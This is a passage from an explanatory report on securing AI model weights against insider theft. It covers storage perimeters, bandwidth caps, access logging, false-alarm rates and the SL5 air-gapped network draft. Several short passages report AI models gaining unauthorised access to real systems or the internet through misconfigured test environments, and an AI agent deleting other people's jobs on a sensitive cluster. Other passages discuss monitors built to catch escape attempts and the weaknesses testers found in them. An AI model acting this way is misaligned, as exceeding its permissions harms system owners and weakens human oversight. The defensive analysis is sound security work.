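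A wrong setting can go unnoticed for a long time, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It then searched records of its own recent tests and found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the test environment.

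Those failures show that a well-resourced developer can believe a boundary is closed when it isn't. They involved test environments and AI models, so they are not evidence of gaps in Anthropic's storage rules. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and a company could likewise verify its storage perimeter regularly.

The table above can serve as a test plan. The security team sets up a bucket in a separate account outside the perimeter, and a program regularly tries to write a harmless file to it from each part of the network, first with a company identity and then with a foreign one. Both attempts should fail, and any success should alert the team immediately. The same program can check that a foreign identity can't read from a company bucket. Running these tests on a schedule and after every policy change would catch bad edits and new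 networks that the controls don't cover.

AWS has an analyser that lists resources shared with outsiders and can show whether the storage rules block unintended access even if a bucket's own settings are careless. Logs of refused requests also help, but Microsoft says its endpoint policies have no centralised logging, so an Azure customer would need to look for attempts in the storage service's own logs.

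### Routes that do not end in a bucket

A rule about buckets covers only requests to a storage service. An insider could try a file-sharing website, a rented server or a physical drive, none of which has a bucket owner to check. Google Cloud says its perimeter doesn't block third-party services on the internet, so companies have to combine it with ordinary network controls. Google Cloud's *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter for a Virtual Private Cloud* requires customers to deny traffic from their networks to external services.

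AWS similarly advises blocking all outgoing internet access except to the AWS services and approved outside services that the work depends on. This also prevents requests from bypassing the endpoint where the destination rule is applied. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The change was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, for which it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

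If outside connections are blocked by default, an engineer who wants a new one has to justify it, so the security team doesn't need to predict every service that might receive a file. Blocking by default is much easier on a training cluster, which needs few outside connections, than on an office network where people browse the web.

Laptops are harder to control because they leave the building. AWS describes an employee who saves data on a laptop at work, then uploads it over a public network. Software that keeps the laptop connected to the company's network reduces this risk, but AWS says such measures are not foolproof. Where a company can't accept the remaining risk, AWS recommends virtual desktops, which let the employee see and control a machine inside the company's network while the files stay there. As a related precaution, Anthropic allows only approved, company-managed devices to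 log in to systems that hold weights.

Some cloud services also let a customer share a stored item with an outside account, or send a service's output to one, without an ordinary upload. The ownership check may not catch this, because the shared item still belongs to the company. AWS advises customers to forbid external sharing or limit it to a few privileged roles, and to monitor for changes that these restrictions miss.

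Careful administrators can close most of these routes, and fully isolating the network would close more. But a company that serves its models through other firms' clouds can't close them all, because somebody has to be able to send weights to those clouds. A rule that checks only the destination can't detect misuse of an approved route, but a bandwidth cap still limits how fast the weights can leave.

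## Limiting how much data can leave

Model weights are much larger than most secrets. An insider can upload a company's source code over an ordinary internet connection in minutes, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 TB. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, argues that this size might make weights much easier to secure than other files. If a data centre's only outside connection can carry a fixed number of bytes a day, nobody can send more than that through it, even after taking over every computer inside.

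Supporters of bandwidth caps see the large size of model weights as the defender's best advantage. Access limits depend on choosing trustworthy people, and destination rules depend on a correct list of destinations, but a cap needs neither because it only counts bytes. It slows a dishonest researcher as much as an intruder using her login, and it still works if she sends the weights to a destination the company approved by mistake. Counting bytes on a cable is also simple enough that a company can check that the equipment does it correctly.

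Greenblatt says that the basic idea wasn't new and that he isn't a security expert. He estimated a 25% chance, roughly, that upload limits could fairly cheaply prevent anyone from extracting the weights unless they got past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that limiting uploads and compressing the model's replies would be a useful line of defence. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that caps are much more likely to make theft harder than to prevent it.

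### How long a copy takes

The time a thief needs follows from a division:

time to copy = bytes to move ÷ permitted rate

Network speeds are usually measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second. At that rate, copying 2 TB takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table lists transfer times for three rates.

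| Permitted rate | Weights alone (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (15 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 33 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 174 days |

A defender should plan with the middle column, because a thief doesn't need the rest of the checkpoint. Compression further reduces how much data the thief has to transfer, so a cap has to be based on less than the raw file size.

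A cap that only delays a copy is safe if the company can step in before the copy finishes:

time to notice + time to stop the transfer < time to copy

An insider could copy a checkpoint during a lunch break at 10 gigabits a second, or overnight at 1 gigabit a second. Limiting the transfer to 1 megabyte a second would give the security team three weeks to detect and stop it.

The highest transfer rate a company can safely allow is the size of the weights divided by the time it needs to notice and stop a transfer. If a security team needs 24 hours to notice a suspicious transfer and another 12 to stop it, the cap for 2 TB of weights must be below about 15 megabytes a second. If an alert could go unread over a three-day weekend, the cap falls to less than 7 megabytes a second. A company that responds faster can therefore allow all its staff more bandwidth.

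### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had implemented preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. Many of its other new measures followed established practice at security-conscious organisations, but the company described this one as more specific to protecting weights. In its full report, Anthropic called the controls experimental.

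The controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic and make a theft easier to spot. When unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone may be taking the weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. This goal matches the safety condition above.

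Anthropic also said that the work had been a "forcing function" for understanding how data flows out of its systems. A company can't choose a sensible cap until it knows what data normally leaves, how much, and when the traffic peaks. A guessed cap may interrupt a forgotten backup or software service. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* notes that teams often leave outgoing traffic open by default because they don't want to break applications that depend on it. This leaves them with little view of what leaves, so unintended flows are harder to detect. Anthropic says that mapping its own flows improved its detection and response. A company would get this benefit even if its first cap were too high to stop a theft.

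In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said only that the controls make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still included the controls in its list of ten. Anthropic hasn't published the permitted rate, which is sensible because it would help a thief plan, but outsiders can't calculate how long a copy would take without it.

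Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, but a bandwidth cap would still slow them because it applies to everyone on the network. This makes it one of the more useful controls on the list for defenders worried about the K.2 scenario, although Anthropic doesn't claim it would stop these insiders.

### The hardware cap in the SL5 draft

An administrator can raise a limit that exists only in software, and so can an intruder who takes over the administrator's account. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave each weight enclave (control SC-7(10) of the SL5 draft). The limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected".

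This aim is much stronger than Anthropic's. If nobody ever notices the transfer, any rate above zero will eventually let the whole model out, so the cap has to make copying take longer than the period during which the company needs to protect the weights. The draft tells companies to choose a limit based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, but it gives no figure.

For a 2 TB checkpoint to take two years to copy, a cap on outgoing data would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. That is plenty for research reports and computer code, but far too little for a popular commercial chatbot.

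Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a tight limit. Systems that need a lot of data can run inside the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. Software inside can remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or combine many results into a summary. The most capable model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

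The draft's main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The output that has to leave such a company might be small. But the method works only if the model is much larger than that output. If it isn't, the draft says companies need other controls.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research had proposed similar hardware in 2024, with upload cables that physically can't carry data quickly and several independent devices to count the bytes. Splitters on the fibre-optic cable would give each device its own copy of the signal. Counting bytes is so simple that a company could build some of the devices from different hardware, so that one hidden flaw wouldn't defeat them all. He also wanted guards to search people leaving the building, since a network cap can't stop someone from carrying out a storage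 drive.

### Rate limits and total budgets

A rate limit slows a transfer but doesn't stop it. Envoy Gateway is software that manages network traffic, and its guide *Bandwidth Limit* describes how this usually works. The software pauses a transfer that has used up its permitted bandwidth, then resumes it when more becomes available. The user generally sees a slow transfer, not a refusal. With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, about 86 gigabytes can leave each day, so copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 23 days unless somebody intervenes.

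A cumulative budget limits the total data that can leave. If a research project has a budget of 200 gigabytes, a continuous transfer at the same rate uses it up in a little over two days, and transfers then stop with a tenth of the weights copied out. Anyone who wants to transfer more has to ask for a larger budget and explain why.

Budgets that refill automatically are much weaker. A budget of 200 GB a month adds up to 2 TB in ten months, so it is effectively a very low rate limit. To keep the protection, a company has to review each renewal or count the total data sent over the life of the model. Greenblatt's most ambitious version uses a lifetime total, keeping everything the servers ever send out below the size of the weights. The SL5 draft combines a hardware rate limit with bandwidth accounting, which could supply the running total.

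A company must also decide whether to apply its cap to each person or to the whole boundary. Commercial storage software already supports limits on individuals. MinIO's *Network QoS*, for example, describes separate bandwidth limits for each bucket and each access key. Personal caps let a company match each person's allowance to their job and see whose traffic is unusual. But if 100 accounts may each send 1 megabyte a second, together they can send 100 megabytes a second, enough to move 2 TB in under six hours.

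A cap on all data crossing the network boundary sets a minimum time for copying a checkpoint out, no matter how many accounts are involved. But everyone shares that cap, so one large legitimate transfer slows down all the others, and engineers will press for a higher limit. It makes sense to use personal caps as well, since they help identify who is using the bandwidth. Neither kind of cap should count the checkpoints that training jobs save to the company's own storage.

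### How much text a model sends to customers

A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic the business needs, and for a model that serves customers, that includes all the model's replies. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. A cap high enough for all that text would also let someone copy out the whole model in about a day.

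The post's estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error. It assumes that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handles about 1 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, at two bytes per token. That is 2 TB a day, not the 500 GB the post gives. With the post's other assumptions unchanged, OpenAI's output would be about 4 TB a day, and a 1 TB model could leave in six hours. A reader's comment under the post, based on other usage figures, suggests 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and models of 1 to 10 TB. All these figures are rough, but under any of them a security team would have at most about ten days to respond.

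However, a thief couldn't easily use the whole allowance because, as another comment points out, somebody would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. The greater danger is the spare capacity that a company keeps for busy periods, plus whatever a thief could take before staff reacted to an outage. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the cap close to actual demand.

Companies can also shrink the replies. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper that accompanies the post, is by Rinberg and four co-authors, including Keri Warr of Anthropic. It describes a method in which identical copies of a small language model run on both sides of the boundary. Each copy predicts the next token of the reply, so the inner side has to send only enough information to correct the prediction. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size,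 and versions of the small model trained on particular subjects reduced it to 9%. If a company lowered its cap to 9% of the previous level, a copy that would have taken one day would take about 11 days.

The paper also tests a more extreme method. A small model drafts an answer, then sends a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten one-bit answers cross the boundary. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on harder ones. According to the post, the method isn't ready for real use because it often fails to produce the better answer. Ordinary compression is more practical for now because the customer receives exactly the same text.

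The busiest commercial services seem unable to stay within Greenblatt's lifetime budget. At 4 TB a day, six months of output comes to more than 700 TB, or about 65 TB when compressed to 9% of its original size. Not all of that text comes from one model, though, and a model that a company uses only internally would produce far less.

Size offers little protection for small models. Greenblatt warned that companies often use their weaker models to generate far more text than their most capable ones, so the weaker models' output is much larger relative to their weights. Customised models can be even harder to protect, because a common way to adapt a model to one customer's needs is to train an add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes and leave the original weights unchanged. The text compression post estimates that a team of about 20 people sends out 0.7 gigabytes of ordinary output a day. A cap at that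 level would let someone copy out an add-on in about 20 minutes to seven hours, depending on its size.

### Routes that need a higher limit

Training clusters don't have to send replies to customers, so a company can set a much lower cap there. But sometimes the company has to send the weights out, as when it releases a new model through other firms' clouds. Under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, sending 2 TB to each of three providers would take more than two months. To avoid that delay, the company would need an exception to the cap.

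An exception to a cap determines the copying time for anyone who can use it. If a company limits ordinary connections to 1 megabyte a second but keeps a 10-gigabit-a-second link to a partner, copying the weights over that link takes 27 minutes instead of 23 days. This is the most serious weakness in the case for caps, because the company has to rely on access limits and destination rules for the route best suited to moving weights.

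A budget can make such a route safer. For a planned release of a 2 TB model to three clouds, the company could open the fast link for a single job with a budget of 6 TB and close it when the job ends. A fourth copy would exceed the budget and fail. The approver could also check the budget easily, because the model's size and the number of destinations are known in advance. This works for occasional releases but less well for links that carry large transfers all day.

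The SL5 draft is stricter and requires transfers too large for the cap to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media, such as storage drives. This keeps the network limit intact, but a few people then carry the entire model, and its safety depends on who holds the drives and the encryption keys.

The rule would also make it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites must exchange gradients, and a full set can be as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the rule. They offer one speculative alternative, exchanging gradients once a day on physical media, and list the problem among the draft's open questions.

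A network cap can also miss copies between two accounts at the same cloud provider, because they may never pass through the capped connection. A cloud customer therefore still needs ownership rules on buckets, however low its bandwidth limit.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that bandwidth controls were a step in that direction. By October 2026, it had prototyped its main workflows under much stricter security. But a company that still sends models to outside clouds needs at least one fast outbound connection. An insider could copy a checkpoint over that connection in under half an hour, so somebody has to notice the copying within minutes.

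## Logging access and flagging unusual copying

Some people need to read the weights, and a few also need a fast connection to send them to partners' clouds. A company can't remove these permissions without stopping the work, but with monitoring it can still notice when someone misuses them and act quickly.

A company can monitor checkpoint copying at its own storage service. Copying a checkpoint out of storage begins with a read, which the service can record whatever route the data takes afterwards. Monitoring also deters employees more than it deters foreign hackers, since the company knows who its employees are and can report them to the police. After a theft, the company can use the records to identify which checkpoint was copied.

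In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that developers of software built on language models should expect security failures as a normal part of running it and should build monitoring that can catch them.

The main objection to flagging unusual copying is that a company can't recall weights once a thief has them. Unless a person or program stops the transfer before it finishes, an alarm only helps to identify the thief and limit the damage.

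### Four kinds of record

No single log records the whole process of copying a checkpoint, from reading the file to uploading it, so a company needs several logs and a way to connect them.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative log | Changes to a bucket's permissions or to the logging settings | Reads and writes of individual files |
| Object-level log | Which identity read or wrote which file, and when | What someone did with the file after reading it |
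| Network flow record | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | The name of the file and the owner of the bucket |
| Endpoint record | Programs and drives that someone used on a laptop or server | Activity on machines without the monitoring software |

Anthropic monitors its servers and employees' devices with systems from its own security team and vendors. It says these systems look for outside attackers and malicious insiders. It also collects logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had expanded monitoring on individual machines so that it can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

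### Switching on object-level logs

The object-level log is the most useful of the four for detecting a copy, but cloud providers often leave it off by default. AWS's *Logging data events* says that CloudTrail, the company's logging service, records reads and writes of stored files only if customers turn this on, and that it charges extra to do so. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says the equivalent logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis product, because they can generate large volumes of data. *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, also from Google Cloud, tells customers to enable them for storage buckets.

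With AWS's default settings, a security team could see that someone had changed a checkpoint bucket's permissions, but not that someone had downloaded every file in it. AWS's security guideline *WKLD.07* recommends object-level logging for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, which includes checkpoints.

The main practical difficulty is the volume of logs. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that a busy bucket can produce thousands of logs in a short time. Customers can control the cost by logging only certain buckets or types of request, but a company that logs only its own checkpoint buckets will not record the upload of a copied checkpoint to outside storage, only the read from its own bucket.

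According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, when one account makes a request to another account's bucket, AWS delivers the record to both accounts. If a developer uses a work login to upload a file to an outside bucket, the request comes from the company's account, so the company can get the record if its settings cover buckets it doesn't own. If both the login and the bucket are personal, the company's object-level logs won't include the upload because neither account belongs to the company.

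AWS has a separate log for that case, which records requests that pass through the company's VPC endpoints. AWS says this log covers activity started by any account and can be used to detect unauthorised data movement. AWS's *Logging network activity events* gives the example of spotting credentials from outside the organisation. Customers have to opt in to this log too.

AWS also redacts or omits some records of refused requests, so the scheduled tests of a data perimeter should also check that each refusal leaves a record and raises an alert.

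### Signals of a possible copy

One scenario in the paper by Zhang and colleagues closely resembles the K.2 case. A malicious insider uses compromised credentials to download the latest weights from a model registry, a company's catalogue of its models. The first warning sign Zhang and colleagues suggest is a download much larger than a routine lookup of information about a model.

Flagging unusually large reads works for a registry where most requests are small. In a training cluster, where jobs read whole checkpoints all day, it makes more sense to compare each read with the task. A researcher who got permission to compare two checkpoints of a trillion parameters each has a reason to read about 4 TB of weights. If she reads ten checkpoints, she has gone well beyond her request, and a program can detect that from the approval record without knowing her usual habits.

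A large read followed by a transfer of similar size to outside storage is a stronger sign of insider copying than either event alone. Large reads and outgoing transfers are both common, but few legitimate jobs involve both in matching amounts. The main exception is a planned release to a partner's cloud. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern, which they call a possible "smash-and-grab".

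The company has to join its object-level logs to its flow records to find the pattern. Flow records identify only machines, so the company also needs to know who was using each machine at the time. The paper argues for collecting these records but gives no measured detection rate for the pattern. It covers attacks on deployed models but not attacks during training, so a company would have to find out for itself how often honest training work produces the same pattern.

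The first attempt to write to an unfamiliar storage account is another useful signal. If the destination rules work, the refused upload triggers the alarm, and the security team has time to ask questions. A successful upload means the rules have a gap, so the team should respond immediately.

A company can also plant decoy checkpoints, files with plausible names that no job uses. Once the company has excluded the backup and scanning programs that open every file, even a small read of a decoy is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues propose a related method for detecting leaks between customers of an AI service by putting a unique made-up string into one customer's session and searching for it in replies to the others. Decoys are most useful against people exploring a system they don't know well, such as an intruder with a stolen login. They offer the least protection against sophisticated insiders,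 such as a developer who works on the model and already knows which checkpoint is real.

### Why content scanners do poorly on weights

Many companies already have data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing files and messages for sensitive content. It works well when the content has a recognisable form. For instance, a payment card number has a standard length and a final digit that can be calculated from the others, so a scanner can find one in a long email. Zhang and colleagues recommend scanning an AI system's replies this way, where a leaked address or card number would appear as text.

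A scanner that searches for patterns such as names or card numbers will find almost nothing to match in a checkpoint, which is mostly a very long list of numbers in binary form. No individual weight is secret, and the file is valuable only as a whole. A scanner on the network also can't read an encrypted upload.

A company can label every file in its checkpoint buckets as restricted. Its software then doesn't need to recognise a file's contents to block or report any attempt to move it. The training job should apply the label when it saves the checkpoint, because people forget to. A label usually belongs to the storage system or the file's metadata, so a new copy may not carry it.

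A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short value calculated from the file's entire contents. Two identical files have the same fingerprint, and two different files almost certainly don't. Zhang and colleagues recommend using fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a model before a server loads it. A security team could also use a list of the company's checkpoint fingerprints to search laptops and shared drives for stray copies, or to confirm that a file found elsewhere came from the company. Fine-tuning a model or converting it to another format produces a new fingerprint, so the list has to update automatically whenever a new version is saved.

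Labels and fingerprints are better at finding exact copies on machines the company controls than at catching an upload in progress. Access and network records are more useful for catching an upload than anything in the file.

### Why most alarms are false

Theft of weights is rare and ordinary work is constant, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

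real share = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 employees for 250 working days a year, or 250,000 person-days. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those person-days, it produces 250 false alarms a year. Suppose also that one employee tries to steal a model every two years and that the detector catches 90% of attempts. It then produces 0.45 true alarms a year on average, so just under 0.2% of all alarms (0.45 ÷ 250.45) are true.

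The company can reduce false alarms by limiting how many people can read the raw weights. If only 50 employees have access, the same detector produces 12.5 false alarms a year. The company can also require a second signal, such as an outgoing transfer of similar size. In the table, this signal is assumed to appear in 80% of the thefts the detector catches, but in only 2% of its false alarms.

| People watched | Signals required | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Real share |
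|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One | 250 | 0.45 | 0.2% |
| 50 | One | 12.5 | 0.45 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | Two | 5 | 0.36 | 7% |
| 50 | Two | 0.25 | 0.36 | 59% |

The high share of real alerts in the last row depends on the two signals rarely raising false alarms together. In practice they often will, because a busy release week brings both large reads and large transfers. If the second signal appeared in 30% of the first one's false alarms, that share would fall from 59% to about 9%. Checking transfers against a list of approved releases would remove many of these shared false alarms.

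Each improvement also has a drawback. Requiring two signals reduces the share of thefts caught from 90% to 72%, so it's better to use the second signal to prioritize alarms than to ignore alarms that lack it. Watching only 50 people misses a thief outside the group who has broken in. A company can avoid that by automatically adding to the group anyone who opens a checkpoint.

The first row is also not as bad as it looks from the percentage, because it amounts to one false alarm per working day, which a small team could investigate. But a real alarm would arrive only about once every 27 months, after more than 500 false ones, and by then the team may expect every alarm to be false.

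A mild automatic response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. If a program pauses the transfer and asks the employee's approver to confirm it, an honest employee loses a few minutes without being accused of anything. Anthropic built a similar system for its AI evaluations after its models reached the internet during tests. When a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic said in its account of those incidents that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

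### How far published test results carry over

Researchers often test insider detection on simulated data from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University, because companies rarely release records of real cases. The data covers logins, emails, web visits and removable drive use in an ordinary office. A good score shows that a method can find planted misbehaviour among simulated office workers, but it is weak evidence about false alarms in a training cluster, where honest people move terabytes every day.

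Anthropic has published results from a setting closer to AI development. Its monitor uses a Claude model to review what Claude Code does during employees' programming sessions. In tests described in February 2026, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated sessions containing subtle attacks. It also caught 98% of the 46 sessions in one set of attacks supplied by outside researchers and all 37 in another.

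These results cover only the first stage. In real use, the monitor flagged roughly 10,000 cases a week. A second model filtered out common false positives, software summarised what remained, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic hadn't tested the filter. If the filter and the review of summaries each kept 90% of the real attacks, the whole process would catch about 74% of them, compared with 91% for the first stage alone.

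The monitor also looks for misbehaving AI agents, which write out their commands and often their reasons, while an employee copying a checkpoint may leave only a few log entries. The more useful lesson for insider detection is that even a monitor that does well in tests can produce far more flags than people can read.

### Anthropic's goal of AI-analysed records

AI review could gather the context that a human investigator would otherwise have to look up. A program that checks the approval, the code change and the release plan together can often explain a 4 TB read within seconds, and send the investigator only the cases it can't explain.

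In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it aims to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The company calls this "eyes on everything". It is one of several goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding but promises to grade publicly.

The target date is 1 January 2027 in both the May and October 2026 versions of Anthropic's roadmap. In late November, Anthropic still listed the goal as open and had published no progress update. The company removed another goal from the page in October after completing it early, so this one was probably unfinished.

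Parts of the system already exist. Besides the central logs and anomaly detection, Anthropic has after-the-fact monitoring, which it said in August it had extended to most internal use of AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that about 50 cases a week reached human reviewers, and that the monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. These gaps matter for insider risk because a company most needs to monitor the people with the most sensitive access.

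### Staff privacy

Employees may reasonably object to having an AI system read everything they do at work. The records can also expose other people's data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent whose logs store customers' full card details, which staff with log access can read. Anthropic let a fairly small minority of employees opt out of its Claude Code monitoring, some because they handled user data that the monitor couldn't yet protect adequately.

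A company can answer much of this objection by monitoring the weights instead of everything employees do at work. To detect a copied checkpoint, it needs to know who read the file, how much data moved and where it went, but it rarely needs the text of anyone's messages. It can tell staff what it records, remove personal details before storing the logs, and keep a record of who searches them. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last two measures, since repeated searches for one person's activity may be a sign of misuse.

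This reply is weaker for "eyes on everything", which is meant to be broad. A central record of all AI development would also be a valuable target, so the company would have to restrict access to it almost as carefully as access to the weights.

### Missing and altered logs

Monitoring fails if an insider can change the logs, or if nobody notices that logging has stopped. AWS suggests that customers consider storing object-level logs in a bucket in a separate account. If different people run that account, someone who can read the checkpoints can't delete the logs. Administrative logs, which are on by default, can show when somebody switches off another log.

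Accidents can do as much damage as tampering. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a single setting that disabled both a group of safety filters and the logging of what they would have flagged. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. It involved contractors' conversations with models, not access to weights, but the same mistake could affect any alarm that depends on the system it monitors. The AI agent that deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster was also outside the monitoring, so Anthropic had no record to confirm that the deletion was a mistake.

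Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the events that a system sends with the events that the monitoring software receives, because a difference may mean that events were lost or tampered with. A company can also generate a harmless test event every hour and raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive. Outside testing helps too. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

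### Alert fatigue

People who see hundreds of false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found this in its checks on training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

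Planted tests are a good remedy. If the security team stages one realistic theft a month, the detector in the first row of the table would produce about 11 more alarms a year that are worth acting on. The share of alarms worth acting on would rise from 0.2% to about 4%, and reviewers would see one about once a month instead of once every two years. The tests would also measure how often reviewers miss a theft and how long they take to respond.

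Even a reviewer who never misses an alarm needs time to read it, and a copy sent over the fast links used for model releases finishes in less than half an hour. Checkpoints that don't have to leave the company are safer stored where no such link exists.

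## Keeping the weights on an isolated network

Supporters of isolation want to remove the route between a checkpoint and outside storage. Destination rules and alarms depend on settings that someone at the company can get wrong or change, and the insider may be the person who manages them. If nothing connects the machines that hold the weights to the outside world, an administrator can't open a route by editing a policy. They would have to bring in equipment and plug it in, which a guard or a colleague might see. Isolation also doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly to an alarm, because the upload can't begin without a link.

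A single wrong setting can compromise a network's isolation. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model briefly exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards. According to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026), OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training, and the models use a stored copy of the web. An AI model exploited this misconfiguration, but an employee could exploit a similar one.

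OpenAI did not fully isolate the network that holds its weights. Kitson says the company considers full isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

### Who wrote the SL5 draft and what it assumes

The SL5 draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026) is a public plan for a fully isolated network. Its six authors belong to a task force founded in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, describes the group as a project within the institute that brings together AI companies, chipmakers, data centre operators and national security officials. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though according to a note, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

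Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker far stronger than one dishonest developer. Their attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such a state could recruit or coerce an employee, so the draft counts insiders among the attack routes. A company worried only about the K.2 scenario could keep the isolated network and leave out other parts of the design, such as the shielding against radio emissions.

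The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. This first draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. It adds guidance to NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. NIST (2026) put the draft on the agenda of a July workshop, in the same session as a data centre security framework from CAISI, NIST's AI standards centre. This shows official interest but does not mean NIST has adopted the draft.

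### How the isolated network works

The company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on what the draft calls the SL5 Network. This network is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connections to outside networks, but it can cover several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites is encrypted by at least two devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

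Training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and running the protected models all need direct access to the weights, so they take place in the weight enclaves inside this network. Each enclave is within one facility, and no network link directly connects two enclaves. Transfers too large for an enclave's hardware bandwidth cap travel on encrypted physical media.

Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so the draft bans interactive coding environments there, which run each command as soon as a researcher enters it. Quick experiments belong on the wider SL5 Network, where AI models can write and run code on confined machines that have no direct access to the weights.

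All this equipment sits in "Red Zones", rooms built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one authorised person at a time. They can't bring in wireless devices, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone below the highest vetting level, including outside technicians, needs an escort.

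Researchers on an isolated network still need new datasets and software. Under the draft, outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated systems screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models. People review what the screening flags.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose the researcher who wants to know why a new checkpoint refuses harmless medical questions now works under these rules. She sits at a terminal in a Red Zone office and writes a program to compare the new checkpoint with the old one. On an ordinary company network, she might be able to open both files and upload them. Here her terminal can't open the files or reach the internet, so even if she has a personal bucket that accepts her login, her request can't get to the cloud provider.

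Her program then goes through testing and signing. If she has hidden an instruction to output the weights, the reviewers may find it before the program accesses a checkpoint. They might miss it, so the design doesn't rely on them alone.

Inside the enclave, the signed program reads two sets of weights, about 4 TB in total, and produces a 50-megabyte table of differences. If the hardware capped outbound transfers at 1 megabyte a second, the table would take 50 seconds to leave the enclave and the weights would take 46 days. Even then, the weights would only have reached the wider SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside storage either.

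She therefore cannot copy the weights to the cloud from her terminal or from the enclave, whatever permissions she holds. She would have to get them out of the building some other way. Thiergart and colleagues give detailed rules for data entering the network and data leaving an enclave, but much less guidance on how a finished result should leave the network. A company would need to design that exit carefully, because an unrestricted drive would undo the protection. Allowing only small, inspected transfers of text or tables would preserve most of it.

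### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt checkpoints in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full control of the machine could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting data only inside protected hardware that the administrator can't look into.

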